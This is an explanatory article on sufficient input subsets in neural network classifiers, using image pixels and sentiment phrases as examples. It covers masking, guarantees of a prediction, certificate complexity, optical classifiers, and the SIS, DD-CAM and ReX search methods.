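# Do neural networks rely on only part of each input? Image pixels and sentiment phrases as test cases

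## What does it mean to say that a network needs only part of an input?

A neural network classifier takes an input and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list. The input consists of features, the units that an analysis treats separately, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a film review. Given a photograph of a dog, a network might assign 0.94 to "dog" and divide the remainder among "wolf", "cat" and the other classes. Given a review, it might assign 0.8 to "positive" and 0.2 to "negative". The class with the highest probability is the network's prediction, and that probability is its confidence. Some sentiment models instead return a single score, say from −1 for the harshest review to 1 for the most enthusiastic, and that score is the prediction.

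A small photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 features. Researchers often try to explain a prediction with a short list of pixels or words, but such a list exists only if the network can do without the rest. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020), a doctoral thesis at Oxford, notes that a model may need every feature of an instance (one particular input), in which case a list of the features it needs would be uninformative. But a model may also rely on only some of the features of each instance. Camburu writes that, arguably, not every pixel is essential for classifying an object, and that in sentiment analysis some sub-phrases can be enough to identify the sentiment.

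The thesis presents these as possibilities in a background chapter, without an experiment. It also variously says that a model "relies" on a subset, that pixels are not "essential" and that phrases are "enough". These are different properties, and a network can have one without the others.

### Masking and sufficient subsets

To test whether part of an input is enough, researchers remove the information in the rest, usually by masking. Masking a feature means either deleting it or replacing it with a baseline value. Deletion works only for models that accept inputs of varying length, as many text models do. A typical image network requires a number at every pixel, so masked pixels are replaced, often with black. For text, the baseline is often a vector of zeros, which replaces the vector that represents the word.

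The choice of baseline affects the answer. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) replaced each masked feature with its average value in the data, after finding that zeros disturbed the predictions more. One can also average the model's output over many replacement values drawn from a distribution, an option that *Explaining by Removing* (2020) includes in its comparison of explanation methods. Either way, a masked input may resemble nothing in the training data (half a dog on a black field, a review with most of its words missing), and the output on it may be a poor guide to how the network ordinarily behaves.

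With a masking method fixed, the definitions are short. Let *m* be the model, *x* the instance and *S* a set of features of *x*. Write *m*(*S*) for the prediction after masking everything outside *S*. Then *S* is a sufficient subset if

*m*(*S*) = *m*(*x*).

The whole input always passes this test, so Camburu adds a second condition. A sufficient subset is minimal if

*m*(*S′*) ≠ *m*(*x*) for every proper subset *S′* of *S*.

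A minimal sufficient subset need not be the smallest one. The same instance can have one minimal sufficient subset of two words and another of five, as long as neither stays sufficient when cut further. Adding features to a sufficient subset can also make it insufficient. In a favourable review that contains the phrase "not boring", the word "great" may suffice alone, while "great" together with "boring" may not. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) therefore uses a separate term, "super sufficient", for a subset that stays sufficient whatever other features of the instance are added.

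A subset *S* of the input is necessary if masking it while leaving the rest in place changes the prediction: *m*(*x* without *S*) ≠ *m*(*x*). *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* uses a stricter definition, under which a subset is necessary only if the prediction without it falls to about the level that the model gives on average when it has no information.

The equals sign also needs interpreting, because masking almost always changes the probability at least slightly. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, require only that the top class stay the same. Carter and colleagues require the output to stay at or above a threshold set in advance, and *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) applies this definition to the pixels of photographs.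 Another option, from *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), is to require a set fraction of the original confidence. Suppose masking everything except a patch of fur leaves "dog" as the top class but lowers its probability from 0.94 to 0.5. The patch is sufficient for the class but not at a threshold of 0.9, and it retains a little over half of the original confidence.

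### A rule with known answers

Camburu illustrates the definitions with a hypothetical sentiment model simple enough to check by hand. The model scores a text 0.9 if it contains "very good"; otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice"; otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good"; and otherwise 0. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a difference of 0.1 counts as a real difference in sentiment. The table gives the scores for two sentences with everything masked except the words on the left.

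| Words left in place | "The movie was good, it was actually nice" | "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| "nice" | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "good" | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "nice" and "good" | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "very" | (absent) | 0 |
| "very" and "nice" | (absent) | 0.7 |
| "very" and "good" | (absent) | 0.9 |
| none | 0 | 0 |

In the sentence that ends in "nice", the only minimal sufficient subset is {"nice"}. The word "good" is redundant there, although it would score 0.6 by itself. In the sentence that ends in "very good", the only minimal sufficient subset is {"very", "good"}, and neither word reaches 0.9 without the other. Masking "very" alone lowers the score to 0.7, so {"very"} is necessary but not sufficient. In this second sentence, "nice" is neither necessary nor sufficient, yet it has a higher Shapley value than "very". Shapley values average a feature's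 effect over all subsets.

These answers depend on the 0.1 tolerance. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) use the same rule in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, where they require "(almost) the same prediction". If the score only had to be above zero, "nice" alone or "good" alone would be enough in both sentences, and "very" would not be needed. A looser definition of "the same prediction" makes the subsets smaller and can make them more numerous.

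### Sufficient under masking, guaranteed, or used

So far, "enough" has meant that the prediction stays the same when the rest of the input is blanked out in one particular way. This is the weakest reading of the claim and the easiest to test, because each subset requires only one run of the network.

A stronger reading is that the subset guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take within a stated range. An early version from logic is the "sufficient reason" in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020). This is a minimal set of an instance's properties that settles the decision by itself, so two instances that share a sufficient reason must receive the same decision. For neural networks, Bassan and colleagues define a similar "robust" sufficient reason, but they limit the range to inputs within a small distance of the original. A probabilistic version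 falls between testing one baseline and covering all values. It fixes the subset, draws the other features at random, and requires the prediction to hold with probability at least δ. Setting δ to 1 restores the full guarantee, which critics cited in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) consider far too strict.

The sentence that ends in "very good" passes the strict test. As long as those two words stay in place, the rule returns 0.9 however the others are rewritten, even if the result reads "not very good". In the other sentence, "nice" alone is sufficient under masking but fails the strict test, because replacing the "was" in front of "good" with "very" raises the score from 0.7 to 0.9. To rule out every such rewrite, one must fix "nice" and enough other words that "very good" cannot appear anywhere. This takes at least five of the eight words, for instance "movie", "was", "it", "was"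 and "nice".

Whether part of an input is enough depends on the stated range of inputs. *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) gives a case with two yes-or-no inputs. If only two combinations of them can occur, either input alone is enough to tell which action is right. If all four can occur, only one of the inputs is enough by itself. A narrow range can also make the guarantee empty. If the range covers only small changes to a photograph, and none of them alters its class, then even a subset with no pixels is "guaranteed" to be enough.

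Text poses a difficulty that fixed-size images do not, because a phrase can appear inside a longer text. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, give the example of "great", which is positive by itself but negative inside "not great". If a phrase is sufficient only when every text containing it gets the same label, then even the complete one-word review "great" is not sufficient. Weinbauer and colleagues found that in SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences and phrases with sentiment labels, 21% of the entries occur inside a longer entry with the opposite label. The figure is high partly because the dataset contains many fragments of its own sentences. Even so, a model that reproduced those labels exactly could not have a sufficient phrase for every entry, whatever method was used to look for one. For a fixed-size image, the full set of pixels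 always guarantees the prediction, so the only question is how large a subset is needed.

The strongest reading is that the network, when given the full input, computes its result from only that part. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) trains a network to mask parts of an image before classifying it, and states that its masks show features that suffice for the prediction but do not recover every feature that contributed to it.

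The readings differ in strength. If a computation uses only the subset, changing the rest of the input cannot alter its result, so the prediction is guaranteed. If the prediction is guaranteed over a range that includes the baseline values, it also survives masking. A model of two-word reviews shows that neither implication can be reversed. Each word is coded as 1 for praise, −1 for a complaint and 0 if masked. The model returns the value of the first word unless that is 0, in which case it returns the value of the second.

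A review with two words of praise, (1, 1), scores 1. If the first word is masked, the model receives (0, 1), which also scores 1, so the second word is a minimal sufficient subset. But the second word doesn't guarantee a score of 1, because (−1, 1) scores −1. The model also didn't use the second word on the full review, where the first word determined the score regardless of the second, so a masking test would wrongly identify the second word as the basis of the prediction.

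Even if a subset of the input guarantees the network's answer, the network may have used the rest of the input too. Suppose a model adds two features, each either 0 or 1, and answers "positive" if the sum is at least 1. On the input (1, 1), either feature alone guarantees the answer, but the model adds both. Real networks are closer to this model than to the two-word rule, since a standard image network performs arithmetic on every pixel it receives. The claim that a network used only the subset is therefore literally false for almost any photograph, and has to be replaced by a claim about how much the remaining pixels contribute.

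### A subset for each input, or one for all

Camburu makes the claim about each input separately, so the subset can change from one input to the next. The dog may be on the left of one photograph and on the right of another, and the phrase that reveals the sentiment may come at the start of one review and at the end of another. Traditional feature selection in statistics instead looks for one fixed set of features to use for all inputs, as when a hospital decides which five measurements to take from every patient. *AFABench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that acquire features step by step, calls such a fixed choice "static".

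In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) built artificial data in which the relevant features differ between instances. Each instance has ten features. The group from which the first feature's value comes determines whether features 2 to 5 or features 6 to 9 govern the label. Five features are therefore enough for any single instance, but a fixed set for all instances needs nine.

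Under the rule for "very good", "nice" and "good", one or two words suffice for each of the two example sentences, but no position can be ignored in every review, because "nice" could appear in any of them. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove a general result of this kind for models with yes-or-no features, using the guaranteed reading. Every feature is either necessary for at least one instance or redundant for all of them, and the features necessary for at least one instance form the only minimal set that works for every input. The number of minimal subsets for a single instance, by contrast, can grow exponentially with the number of features.

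Experiments with images suggest the same thing. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) describes a system that starts with a blank image and uncovers one patch at a time, choosing each based on what it has already uncovered. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it chose from 64 patches per image. With 6 to 20 patches it was clearly more accurate than a fixed selection, though with very few patches it was slightly less accurate. The system learned to classify from partial images, so the result concerns how much information the patches carry and does not establish that an ordinary network ignores the others.

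The distinction also affects how much a masking test proves. Suppose one fixed set of features passes the test on every possible input, with all combinations of values allowed. Two inputs that agree on those features become identical once the rest is masked, so they must have had the same prediction before masking. *Less Is Harder Than More* notes that, in this case, filling in defaults preserves the output if and only if the retained features determine it. This argument fails when each input has its own subset, because another input that shares the retained pixels or words may need a different subset and may receive a different prediction.

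## Why might most pixels or words be unnecessary?

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually show almost the same thing. If one pixel shows blue sky, the next one probably does too, so half the pixels are often enough to guess the rest fairly well. JPEG compression exploits this repetition by rewriting an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine ripples. Porat, Eden and Cohen (2026) point out in *LIPS-PC* that a few of the broadest patterns hold most of a natural image's energy. A network that loses every second pixel therefore loses little information.

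The same repetition can also make it useful for a network to combine many pixels. Kanwal, Johnstone and colleagues (2026), in *Single Pixel Image Classification using an Ultrafast Digital Light Projector*, trained a network on black-and-white handwritten digits after adding random noise to each pixel separately. Accuracy stayed above 95% even with enough noise to blur the digits visibly. A network that combines many pixels can reduce this noise by averaging, since the mean of 100 equally noisy copies of a value has a tenth of the noise. A small subset of pixels could plausibly be enough because of this redundancy, but that doesn't make it likely that a trained network uses only such a subset.

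An object may also fill only a small part of the frame. A dog that occupies 60 by 60 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph takes up about 7% of it, and the rest may be lawn. *Minimalist Vision with Freeform Pixels* (Klotz and Nayar, 2025) makes a similar point about cameras, noting that a small square pixel has a good chance of recording something irrelevant to the task. For classifiers, the argument assumes that the evidence for "dog" lies in the dog's pixels. But lawns and leads often appear in photographs of dogs, so a network can learn to rely on them too.

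A label contains far less information than an input. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely classes takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. One of ten digits takes 3.3 bits, and a choice between positive and negative takes 1. An uncompressed colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 1.2 million bits, 24 for each pixel, so a single pixel could encode the label. But photographs don't encode their class in a single pixel, and the calculation doesn't show how many pixels are needed to determine it.

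In reviews, a few opinion words carry much of the sentiment. "Phenomenal" nearly always signals praise, while "the", "was" and the director's name can appear in positive or negative reviews. Reviewers also tend to repeat their opinion in different words. Carter and colleagues applied their search for sufficient subsets to a network that scores beer reviews. In one enthusiastic review, they found three non-overlapping groups of words, each enough by itself for a positive aroma score.

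### Maxima and saturated probabilities

Some of the arithmetic inside networks also makes further evidence redundant. The clearest case is the maximum. PointNet, a network that classifies three-dimensional shapes from lists of points, has the form

*f*(*X*) = *ρ*(max *φ*(*x*)),

where the maximum runs over all points *x* in the shape *X*, as the survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) sets out. The function *φ* turns each point into a list of *K* numbers. For each position in the list, the network keeps only the largest value that any point achieves, and *ρ* computes the label from those *K* maxima. At most *K* points can therefore determine the result. *PointNet* (2016) calls them critical points and notes that losing other points leaves the list of maxima exactly as it was. One can even add points, provided that none of them exceeds an existing maximum. Within that range, the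 critical points are a guaranteed sufficient subset.

The critical points are not necessary, at least for most shapes. *Learning to Sample* (2018) describes a test that removes them and keeps all the other points. Accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 87.7%. When the point with the highest value for a feature is removed, another point often has a value nearly as high.

Much of the input may also be unnecessary because the network's output saturates. A two-class network typically adds up its evidence into a total *z* and converts that into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which flattens out as it approaches 1. Suppose a review contains eight favourable phrases and each adds 1 to *z*. The network's confidence is then 0.9997. Masking four of the phrases lowers it by less than two percentage points, to 0.98. With two phrases left it is 0.88, and with one it is 0.73.

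At a threshold of 0.9, any three of the eight phrases are sufficient, so the review has 56 minimal sufficient subsets. A network that takes a maximum discards the lower values, whereas one whose output saturates uses all the evidence, but the later phrases barely change the final probability.

Carter and colleagues describe a model whose score is the lowest of several scores, each computed from a separate group of features and each above the threshold. Masking any group can lower the model's score, so their procedure returns one large subset containing all the groups. If the model takes the highest score instead, the procedure returns each group as a separate sufficient subset.

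### Functions that need every input

Whether small subsets exist therefore depends on the function that the network computes. Complexity theory has a standard measure of this, called certificate complexity, which Buhrman and de Wolf (2002) survey in *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*. For a function *f* of *n* inputs, each either 0 or 1, and a particular instance *x*, it is the smallest number of inputs that fixes the function's value:

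*C*(*f*, *x*) = min { |*S*| : *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x*) for every *y* that agrees with *x* on *S* }.

This is the size of the smallest subset of features that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) presents the search for such subsets as an abstract version of explaining a black-box model's prediction.

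A 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, each either on or off in this example. The OR function returns "yes" if at least one pixel is on. Knowing that one pixel is on is therefore enough to guarantee a "yes", but guaranteeing a "no" requires knowing that all 784 are off, because any pixel left out might have been on.

Majority returns "yes" if more than half of the 784 pixels are on, which means at least 393. Guaranteeing "yes" therefore requires fixing 393 pixels that are on, while guaranteeing "no" requires fixing 392 that are off, so that at most 392 can be on. Parity returns "yes" if the number of pixels that are on is odd. Switching any single pixel reverses the answer, so guaranteeing it for any image requires fixing all 784 pixels.

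The masking test gives very different sizes for the same functions. The last column of the table shows the smallest subset of pixels that keeps the answer the same when all other pixels are switched off.

| Function and answer | Pixels needed for a guarantee | Pixels needed when the rest are switched off |
|---|---|---|
| OR, "yes" | 1 | 1 |
| OR, "no" | 784 | 0 |
| Majority, "yes" | 393 | 393 |
| Majority, "no" | 392 | 0 |
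| Parity, "yes" | 784 | 1 |
| Parity, "no" | 784 | 0 |

Parity, meaning whether the number of pixels that are on is odd or even, depends on every pixel. But if the number is odd, keeping any one of those pixels and blanking the rest leaves one pixel on, which is again odd, so a single pixel passes the masking test. Parity is also a counterexample to the argument from short labels, because its answer is only 1 bit long.

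Parity is an extreme case, but every function that depends only on how many pixels are on has a similar difficulty, unless it gives the same answer for all images. Its answer must change somewhere between *k* and *k* + 1 pixels. With *k* pixels on, switching on any of the 784 − *k* others changes the answer, so a guarantee must include all of those. With *k* + 1 on, switching off any of them changes the answer, so a guarantee must include all *k* + 1. The two numbers add up to 785, so one of them is at least 393. In the worst case, then, no such function needs fewer pixels than majority. *Lower bounds on quantum query complexity for symmetric functions* (Nair, Patro and Mittal, 2021) gives the general result that the number of inputs needed for a guarantee in the worst case grows in proportion to the total number of inputs.

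Other functions depend on all their inputs but need only a few of them on any one instance. Buhrman and de Wolf describe the address function, in which the first *k* inputs form a binary number that selects one of 2^*k* further inputs, and the function returns that input's value. With *k* = 9 there are 521 inputs, but ten are always enough to determine the output: the nine that give the address and the one they select. Camburu's claim describes this behaviour.

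A full guarantee can also require far more features than an almost certain one. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, note that one feature can determine a prediction with an error of 1% even when the only subset with no error contains every feature. For example, a classifier might copy the first of 784 pixels, except on the 783 images that differ from one particular image in exactly one pixel other than the first, where it gives the opposite answer. For that image, the first pixel predicts the answer almost perfectly if the other pixels vary at random, because the exceptions are a tiny fraction of all images. But leaving any other pixel free allows one of the exceptions, so a guarantee has to fix all 784.

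Allowing some error does not help with parity. Leaving out a single pixel that is equally likely to be on or off makes the answer no better than a coin toss.

### Presence and absence

Many labels work like a logical OR. For example, a scan shows a tumour if at least one of its regions does. Suppose a classifier divides a scan into 16 regions and outputs "tumour present" whenever it detects a tumour in any of them, regardless of what the other regions contain. One region with a detected tumour is then enough to guarantee that output, while guaranteeing "no tumour" requires all 16 regions.

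*Decision Trees*, a draft textbook chapter by Arora and Barak (2006), gives a general reason for this asymmetry. Any set of inputs that guarantees "yes" must share at least one input with any set that guarantees "no", and the two sets must give that input different values. Otherwise, a single instance could contain both sets, and the function would have to return both answers. Any one of the 16 regions could establish on its own that a tumour is present, so a guarantee of "no tumour" must include all 16.

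One answer can require much more evidence than the other, even when neither is easy to establish. Arora and Barak use the example of whether a network of nodes and links is connected. In a network of ten towns, there are 45 pairs that a direct road might join. If the towns are all connected, nine suitably chosen roads prove it. If they form two groups of five, with a road between every pair inside each group, then proving that no route joins the groups requires checking all 25 pairs with one town in each group.

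A classifier that knows how common tumours are can rule them out without reading the whole image, if it accepts some error. If each of the 16 regions independently has a 1% chance of containing a tumour, then a classifier that reads 12 regions and finds nothing has a 3.9% chance of missing one in the other four. To keep that chance at 1% or less, it must read 15. But a classifier that read nothing and always answered "no tumour" would be right 85% of the time. A small subset may therefore seem sufficient for a common answer only because that answer is usually correct.

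Masking makes the problem worse, because if a model already outputs "no tumour" for a blank scan, the empty subset passes the test. Carter and colleagues treat this case separately. When the average input already leads to the decision, they call it a default decision, and their procedure returns no subset because nothing in the particular input stands out as responsible.

Most photographs in a dataset of 1,000 object classes have labels that name something visible, so a small subset of the pixels is more likely to be enough to classify them. Inspection tasks often also have a label for the absence of something. For instance, the X-ray images of welds that Porat and colleagues use have three labels for kinds of defect and a fourth for "no defect".

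Likewise, a single phrase may be enough to make a review positive, but a review can be neutral because it contains no opinion. Under Camburu's rule for "very good", "nice" and "good", the sentence "The film runs for two hours" scores 0. Replacing any one of its six words with "nice" would raise the score to 0.7, so all six must be fixed to guarantee a score of 0. Masking every word also gives a score of 0, so the masking test requires none of them.

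A review can also be neutral because its opinions cancel out, as in "wonderful acting, dreadful script". Then even the masking test may require both phrases, since removing either one leaves only praise or only criticism.

When a label describes a count, the number of regions needed to guarantee it depends on the exact label. Consider a scene of 16 regions, each of which holds at most one person. Three occupied regions are enough to guarantee "at least three people", while "fewer than three" requires 14 empty ones. "Exactly three" requires all 16, because three must be occupied and the other 13 must be empty.

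The word "great" signals praise only if no negation reverses it. The negation need not be next to "great", as in "I wouldn't say that this film, for all its famous cast, was great", so a guarantee has to include every position where one could appear. Two negations can also cancel each other ("nobody could say it wasn't great"), so the polarity depends on whether the number of negations is odd or even, as in parity. Writers rarely use more than two, so longer chains seldom matter for real reviews, but a guarantee over all possible wordings has to cover them too.

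### Few measurements, many pixels

The argument from short labels fails because a small amount of information can be spread over many pixels. A light sensor that measures the total light from the 784-pixel digit precisely enough can count the pixels that are on. That count determines OR, majority and parity, and it carries less than 10 bits because it takes one of 785 values. But computing it from the pixels one at a time requires reading all 784.

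Optical classifiers use measurements of this kind. In *LIPS-PC*, Porat and colleagues simulate a sensor that records only the total light from an object while a projector illuminates it with a sequence of patterns. Each reading is a weighted sum of all the pixels:

*y*ᵢ = Σⱼ *D*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ,

where *x*ⱼ is the brightness of pixel *j* and *D*ᵢⱼ is its weight in pattern *i*. The same patterns serve for every image, and a small network classifies the list of readings without reconstructing a picture. On handwritten digits enlarged to 32 by 32 pixels, eight readings gave an accuracy of 95.36%.

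That accuracy depended on training the patterns together with the classifier. With eight readings, random patterns gave an accuracy of 60.44%, and the best standard set gave 80.39%. The choice of patterns mattered much less with 128 readings, where all the sets came within half a percentage point of one another, at around 99%.

*Spectrally-Encoded Single-Pixel Machine Vision Using Diffractive Networks* (Li, Mengu and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier device that identifies a digit from ten readings. Light from the digit passes through three layers shaped to redistribute it, and a detector measures its power at ten wavelengths, one for each possible digit. The wavelength with the most power gives the answer. The design reached 95.05% accuracy in simulation. The team then built the device and tested it on fifty 3D-printed digits that the simulation had classified correctly, and it classified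 88% of them correctly. A second network could reconstruct images of the digits from the ten readings, so the readings contained more information than the class.

Kanwal and colleagues built a system that projects 144 patterns of light and dark blocks onto each digit. Accuracy was above 90% with all the patterns and still about 78% with only the first quarter, which have the coarsest blocks. The finest patterns gave lower accuracy than an equal number of coarse ones. Much of what distinguishes one digit from another therefore lies in its broad layout. This fits the argument from redundancy, but the layout depends on many pixels together. A few readings can capture it only because each one combines light from across the image.

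Klotz and Nayar replaced the usual grid of square pixels with a few light detectors, each behind a printed mask that lets in different amounts of light from different parts of the scene. A network learned the masks for a particular task. In simulations of a busy office, two of these detectors were enough to count people about as accurately as a conventional 64 by 64 grid, which has 4,096 pixels.

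How many detectors a network needs depends on the task. Klotz and Nayar trained a new network to identify faces from the readings of 16 masks designed for counting people, and it recognised only 2% of images of 100 individuals. They expect tasks as detailed as identifying faces to need nearly as many detectors as an ordinary camera has pixels, even with masks designed for those tasks.

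## How is a sufficient subset found?

The most direct way to find the smallest sufficient subset is to test every subset of the input, but an input with *n* features has 2^*n* of them. Five words have 32 subsets and twenty words have about a million, which a computer can still check. A 784-pixel image of a digit has about 10^236. Fixing the subset's size in advance doesn't reduce the number enough. The film reviews used by Chen and colleagues average 231 words, and a review of that length has about 10^17 subsets of ten words. Testing them all at a million runs of the network per second would take about 3,000 years.

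Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) note in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* that finding an exactly minimal set of pixels is DP-complete. This makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every network. Practical methods therefore test only a tiny fraction of the subsets, which leaves some uncertainty about how close the result is to minimal.

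### Removing one feature at a time

Carter and colleagues call their method Sufficient Input Subsets, or SIS. It has three stages:

1. Starting from the whole input, try masking each remaining feature separately, then mask the one whose loss leaves the network's confidence highest. Repeat until nothing is left, and record the order.
2. Starting from the fully masked input, restore the features in reverse order, beginning with the last one removed. Stop as soon as the confidence reaches the threshold. The restored features form a sufficient subset.
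3. Mask that subset for good and repeat both stages on the other features, until those features together no longer reach the threshold.

For example, a sentiment model might add up a score for each word: 3 for "superb", 2 for "fun", −1 for "slow", and 0 for "the", "plot" and any masked word. It converts the total *z* into a probability that the text is positive, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The text "The plot: slow, fun, superb" has a total of 4, which gives a confidence of 0.982. With a threshold of 0.9, the first stage runs as follows.

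| Word masked | Words left | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | the, plot, slow, fun, superb | 0.982 |
| "slow" | the, plot, fun, superb | 0.993 |
| "the" | plot, fun, superb | 0.993 |
| "plot" | fun, superb | 0.993 |
| "fun" | superb | 0.953 |
| "superb" | (none) | 0.5 |

Restoring "superb" brings the confidence back to 0.953, so {"superb"} is the first sufficient subset. The other four words have a total of 1 and a confidence of 0.731, which is below the threshold, so the search stops with one subset.

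"Slow" lowers the confidence, which would be 0.993 without it, yet it appears in no subset that the search returns. Carter and colleagues show that, for any model that adds up its evidence in this way, SIS leaves out every feature that counts against the prediction. "Fun" is missing too, although it is necessary at a threshold of 0.9, since masking it alone in the full text lowers the confidence to 0.881. In the full text, "fun" is needed to offset "slow", but masking everything except "superb" removes "slow" as well.

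A search that starts with no features and adds the most helpful one each time can include unnecessary features when one feature's effect depends on others. For "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", under Camburu's rule, such a search would begin with "nice", the highest-scoring single word, and would then still need "very" and "good". Backward selection discards "nice" early, because masking it while "very good" remains does not lower the score, and returns {"very", "good"}.

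The first stage continues until it has masked every feature, even after the confidence falls below the threshold, because the confidence can rise above it again. In an example from Carter and colleagues, the confidence for a handwritten 9 fell below the threshold of 0.7 partway through, then rose above it again when fewer pixels remained. Stopping at the first fall would have produced a much larger subset.

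### What backward selection guarantees

Carter and colleagues prove two propositions. The first is that no single feature can be removed from a returned subset without the confidence falling below the threshold. This is because the backward pass, after reaching that subset, tried masking each of its features in turn and kept the best outcome. If any of those outcomes had met the threshold, the rebuilding stage would have stopped at a smaller subset. They also prove, as part of the first proposition, that the returned subset is the smallest sufficient one that the backward pass went through.

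This condition is weaker than minimality in Camburu's sense, which also requires that no group of features can be removed together. For example, if the task is parity and three pixels are on, switching off any one changes the answer from odd to even, so no single pixel can be removed. Switching off two leaves one on, so the answer is still odd. The set of three therefore meets the condition in the proposition but isn't minimal.

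The second proposition is that, after masking all the returned subsets, the confidence on the rest of the input is below the threshold (unless the subsets cover the whole input). The rest may still contain a sufficient subset. In the five-word example, lower the threshold to 0.85. SIS again returns {"superb"} and stops, because the confidence on the other four words is only 0.731. But {"fun"} is also sufficient, with a confidence of 0.881. SIS misses it because it tests the four words together, and "slow" lowers their confidence.

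SIS also lists only a few of the sufficient subsets when evidence is plentiful, because the subsets it returns can't overlap. The earlier review with eight favourable phrases has 56 minimal sufficient subsets, but SIS would return two and stop, since the two remaining phrases fall short of the threshold.

The number of network runs grows with the square of the number of features. With *p* features, the backward pass runs the network *p* times to choose the first one to mask, *p* − 1 times to choose the next, and so on, for a total of *p*(*p* + 1)/2 runs. That is 15 runs for the five words and 307,720 for a 784-pixel digit. Finding *k* subsets takes on the order of *p*²*k* runs. Testing all the candidates at each step in parallel reduces the waiting time to the order of *pk* steps, but doesn't reduce the total computation.

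### Removing features in groups

For a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, one backward pass would take about 4 billion runs of the network. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* therefore introduces a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS, which computes the gradient of the confidence with respect to the mask. This gradient estimates, for all the pixels at once, how the confidence would change if each were masked slightly. The method masks the 100 pixels whose removal should leave the confidence highest, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. This takes about 900 gradient computations per photograph, and a batch of 32 photographs took one to two minutes on ten graphics processors.

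The final stage still restores pixels until the network itself reaches the threshold, so the subset is always sufficient. But it may be larger than necessary, because a gradient describes the effect of a small change and masking a pixel is a large change. The method also restores pixels in blocks of 100, so up to 99 pixels in the last block may be unnecessary.

The choice of search also affects where the subset lies. On CIFAR-10, the same paper found that the gradient version tended to select pixels near the edges of the image, even when it masked only one pixel at a time. With the original SIS, the subsets for one network had clustered along the bottom border because of how the program broke ties between pixels. When the researchers broke ties at random, the selected pixels moved towards the centre. All these subsets passed the test, so their position depends partly on the search and doesn't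 directly show which parts of the image the network relies on most.

*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) removes features in groups in a different way, adapted from a software engineering method called delta debugging. Delta debugging takes an input that crashes a program and looks for a small part of it that still causes the crash. *DD-CAM* looks for a small set of features that preserves a network's top class. It divides the features into two groups and masks one. If the top class stays the same, it discards that group and starts again with the rest. If it can't discard either group, it divides the features more finely, down to single features if necessary.

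Suppose there are eight features, and the prediction requires numbers 2 and 4. Masking 1 to 4 changes the class, but masking 5 to 8 doesn't, so the search discards 5 to 8 in one step. It can't discard either half of the remaining four, because each contains a required feature. It then tests single features and discards 1. It starts again with 2, 3 and 4, discards 3, and stops at {2, 4}, because masking either one changes the class. As with SIS, no single feature can be removed from the result. For *M* features, the search needs on the order of *M* log *M* runs in favourable cases and *M*² in the worst case.

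DD-CAM uses features inside the network rather than pixels. In convolutional networks, these are feature maps, grids that record where a learned pattern occurs in the image. In vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, they are patch tokens, lists of numbers that represent the patches. DD-CAM masks these tokens just before the transformer's last block, after earlier blocks have mixed information between patches. Even if five tokens are enough at that point, the network may need far more than five patches to compute them. Khadka and colleagues chose internal features partly because zero is a natural baseline for them, whereas a pixel set to zero is black, which is still a visible colour.

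They also use a shortcut for networks whose last layer adds up the contributions of the feature maps. The search tests each map only once, and they state that the result has the same guarantee. The guarantee holds if every map supports the prediction, but it can fail if some count against it. In the five-word example, testing "superb", "fun", "slow", "the" and "plot" in that order, at a threshold of 0.9, would keep both "superb" and "fun". "Fun" is needed only while "slow" is present, but a single pass doesn't return to "fun" after discarding "slow".

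### Ranking pixels from random partitions

A search can also begin with large areas of an image and examine only the promising ones more closely. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) does this with a tool called ReX, which divides the image into four rectangles at random and tests combinations of them with the rest masked. Of the 15 combinations that keep at least one rectangle, one is the full image, so 14 need testing.

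Each rectangle then receives a score called its responsibility, which is 1 divided by the number of rectangles in the smallest combination that includes that rectangle and preserves the class. As *You Only Explain Once* (2023) explains, a part that suffices alone has a responsibility of 1, while each of five parts that are all needed together has 1/5. If the two rectangles on the left preserve the class together but not separately, each gets 1/2.

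ReX next divides each rectangle in a successful combination into four smaller ones and repeats the test. When a combination contains two rectangles, ReX keeps one intact while dividing the other, then does the reverse. By default, it continues with only the smallest successful combination. It stops when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four parts have the same responsibility.

One partition can be misleading. If the object lies exactly in the centre, each quarter of the image contains a piece of it, and all four may be equally important. ReX therefore repeats the process from 20 random partitions and averages the scores into a responsibility map of the whole image. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of its middle, the map from one partition was crude, but after more partitions it showed two peaks, one on each side of the person.

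The last step of ReX resembles the rebuilding stage of SIS. ReX starts with a fully masked image, adds pixels from the highest responsibility to the lowest, and stops when the network returns the original class. The number of network runs grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels, whereas in SIS it grows with the square of the number of pixels. In Chockler and colleagues' experiments, ReX took about six seconds per image.

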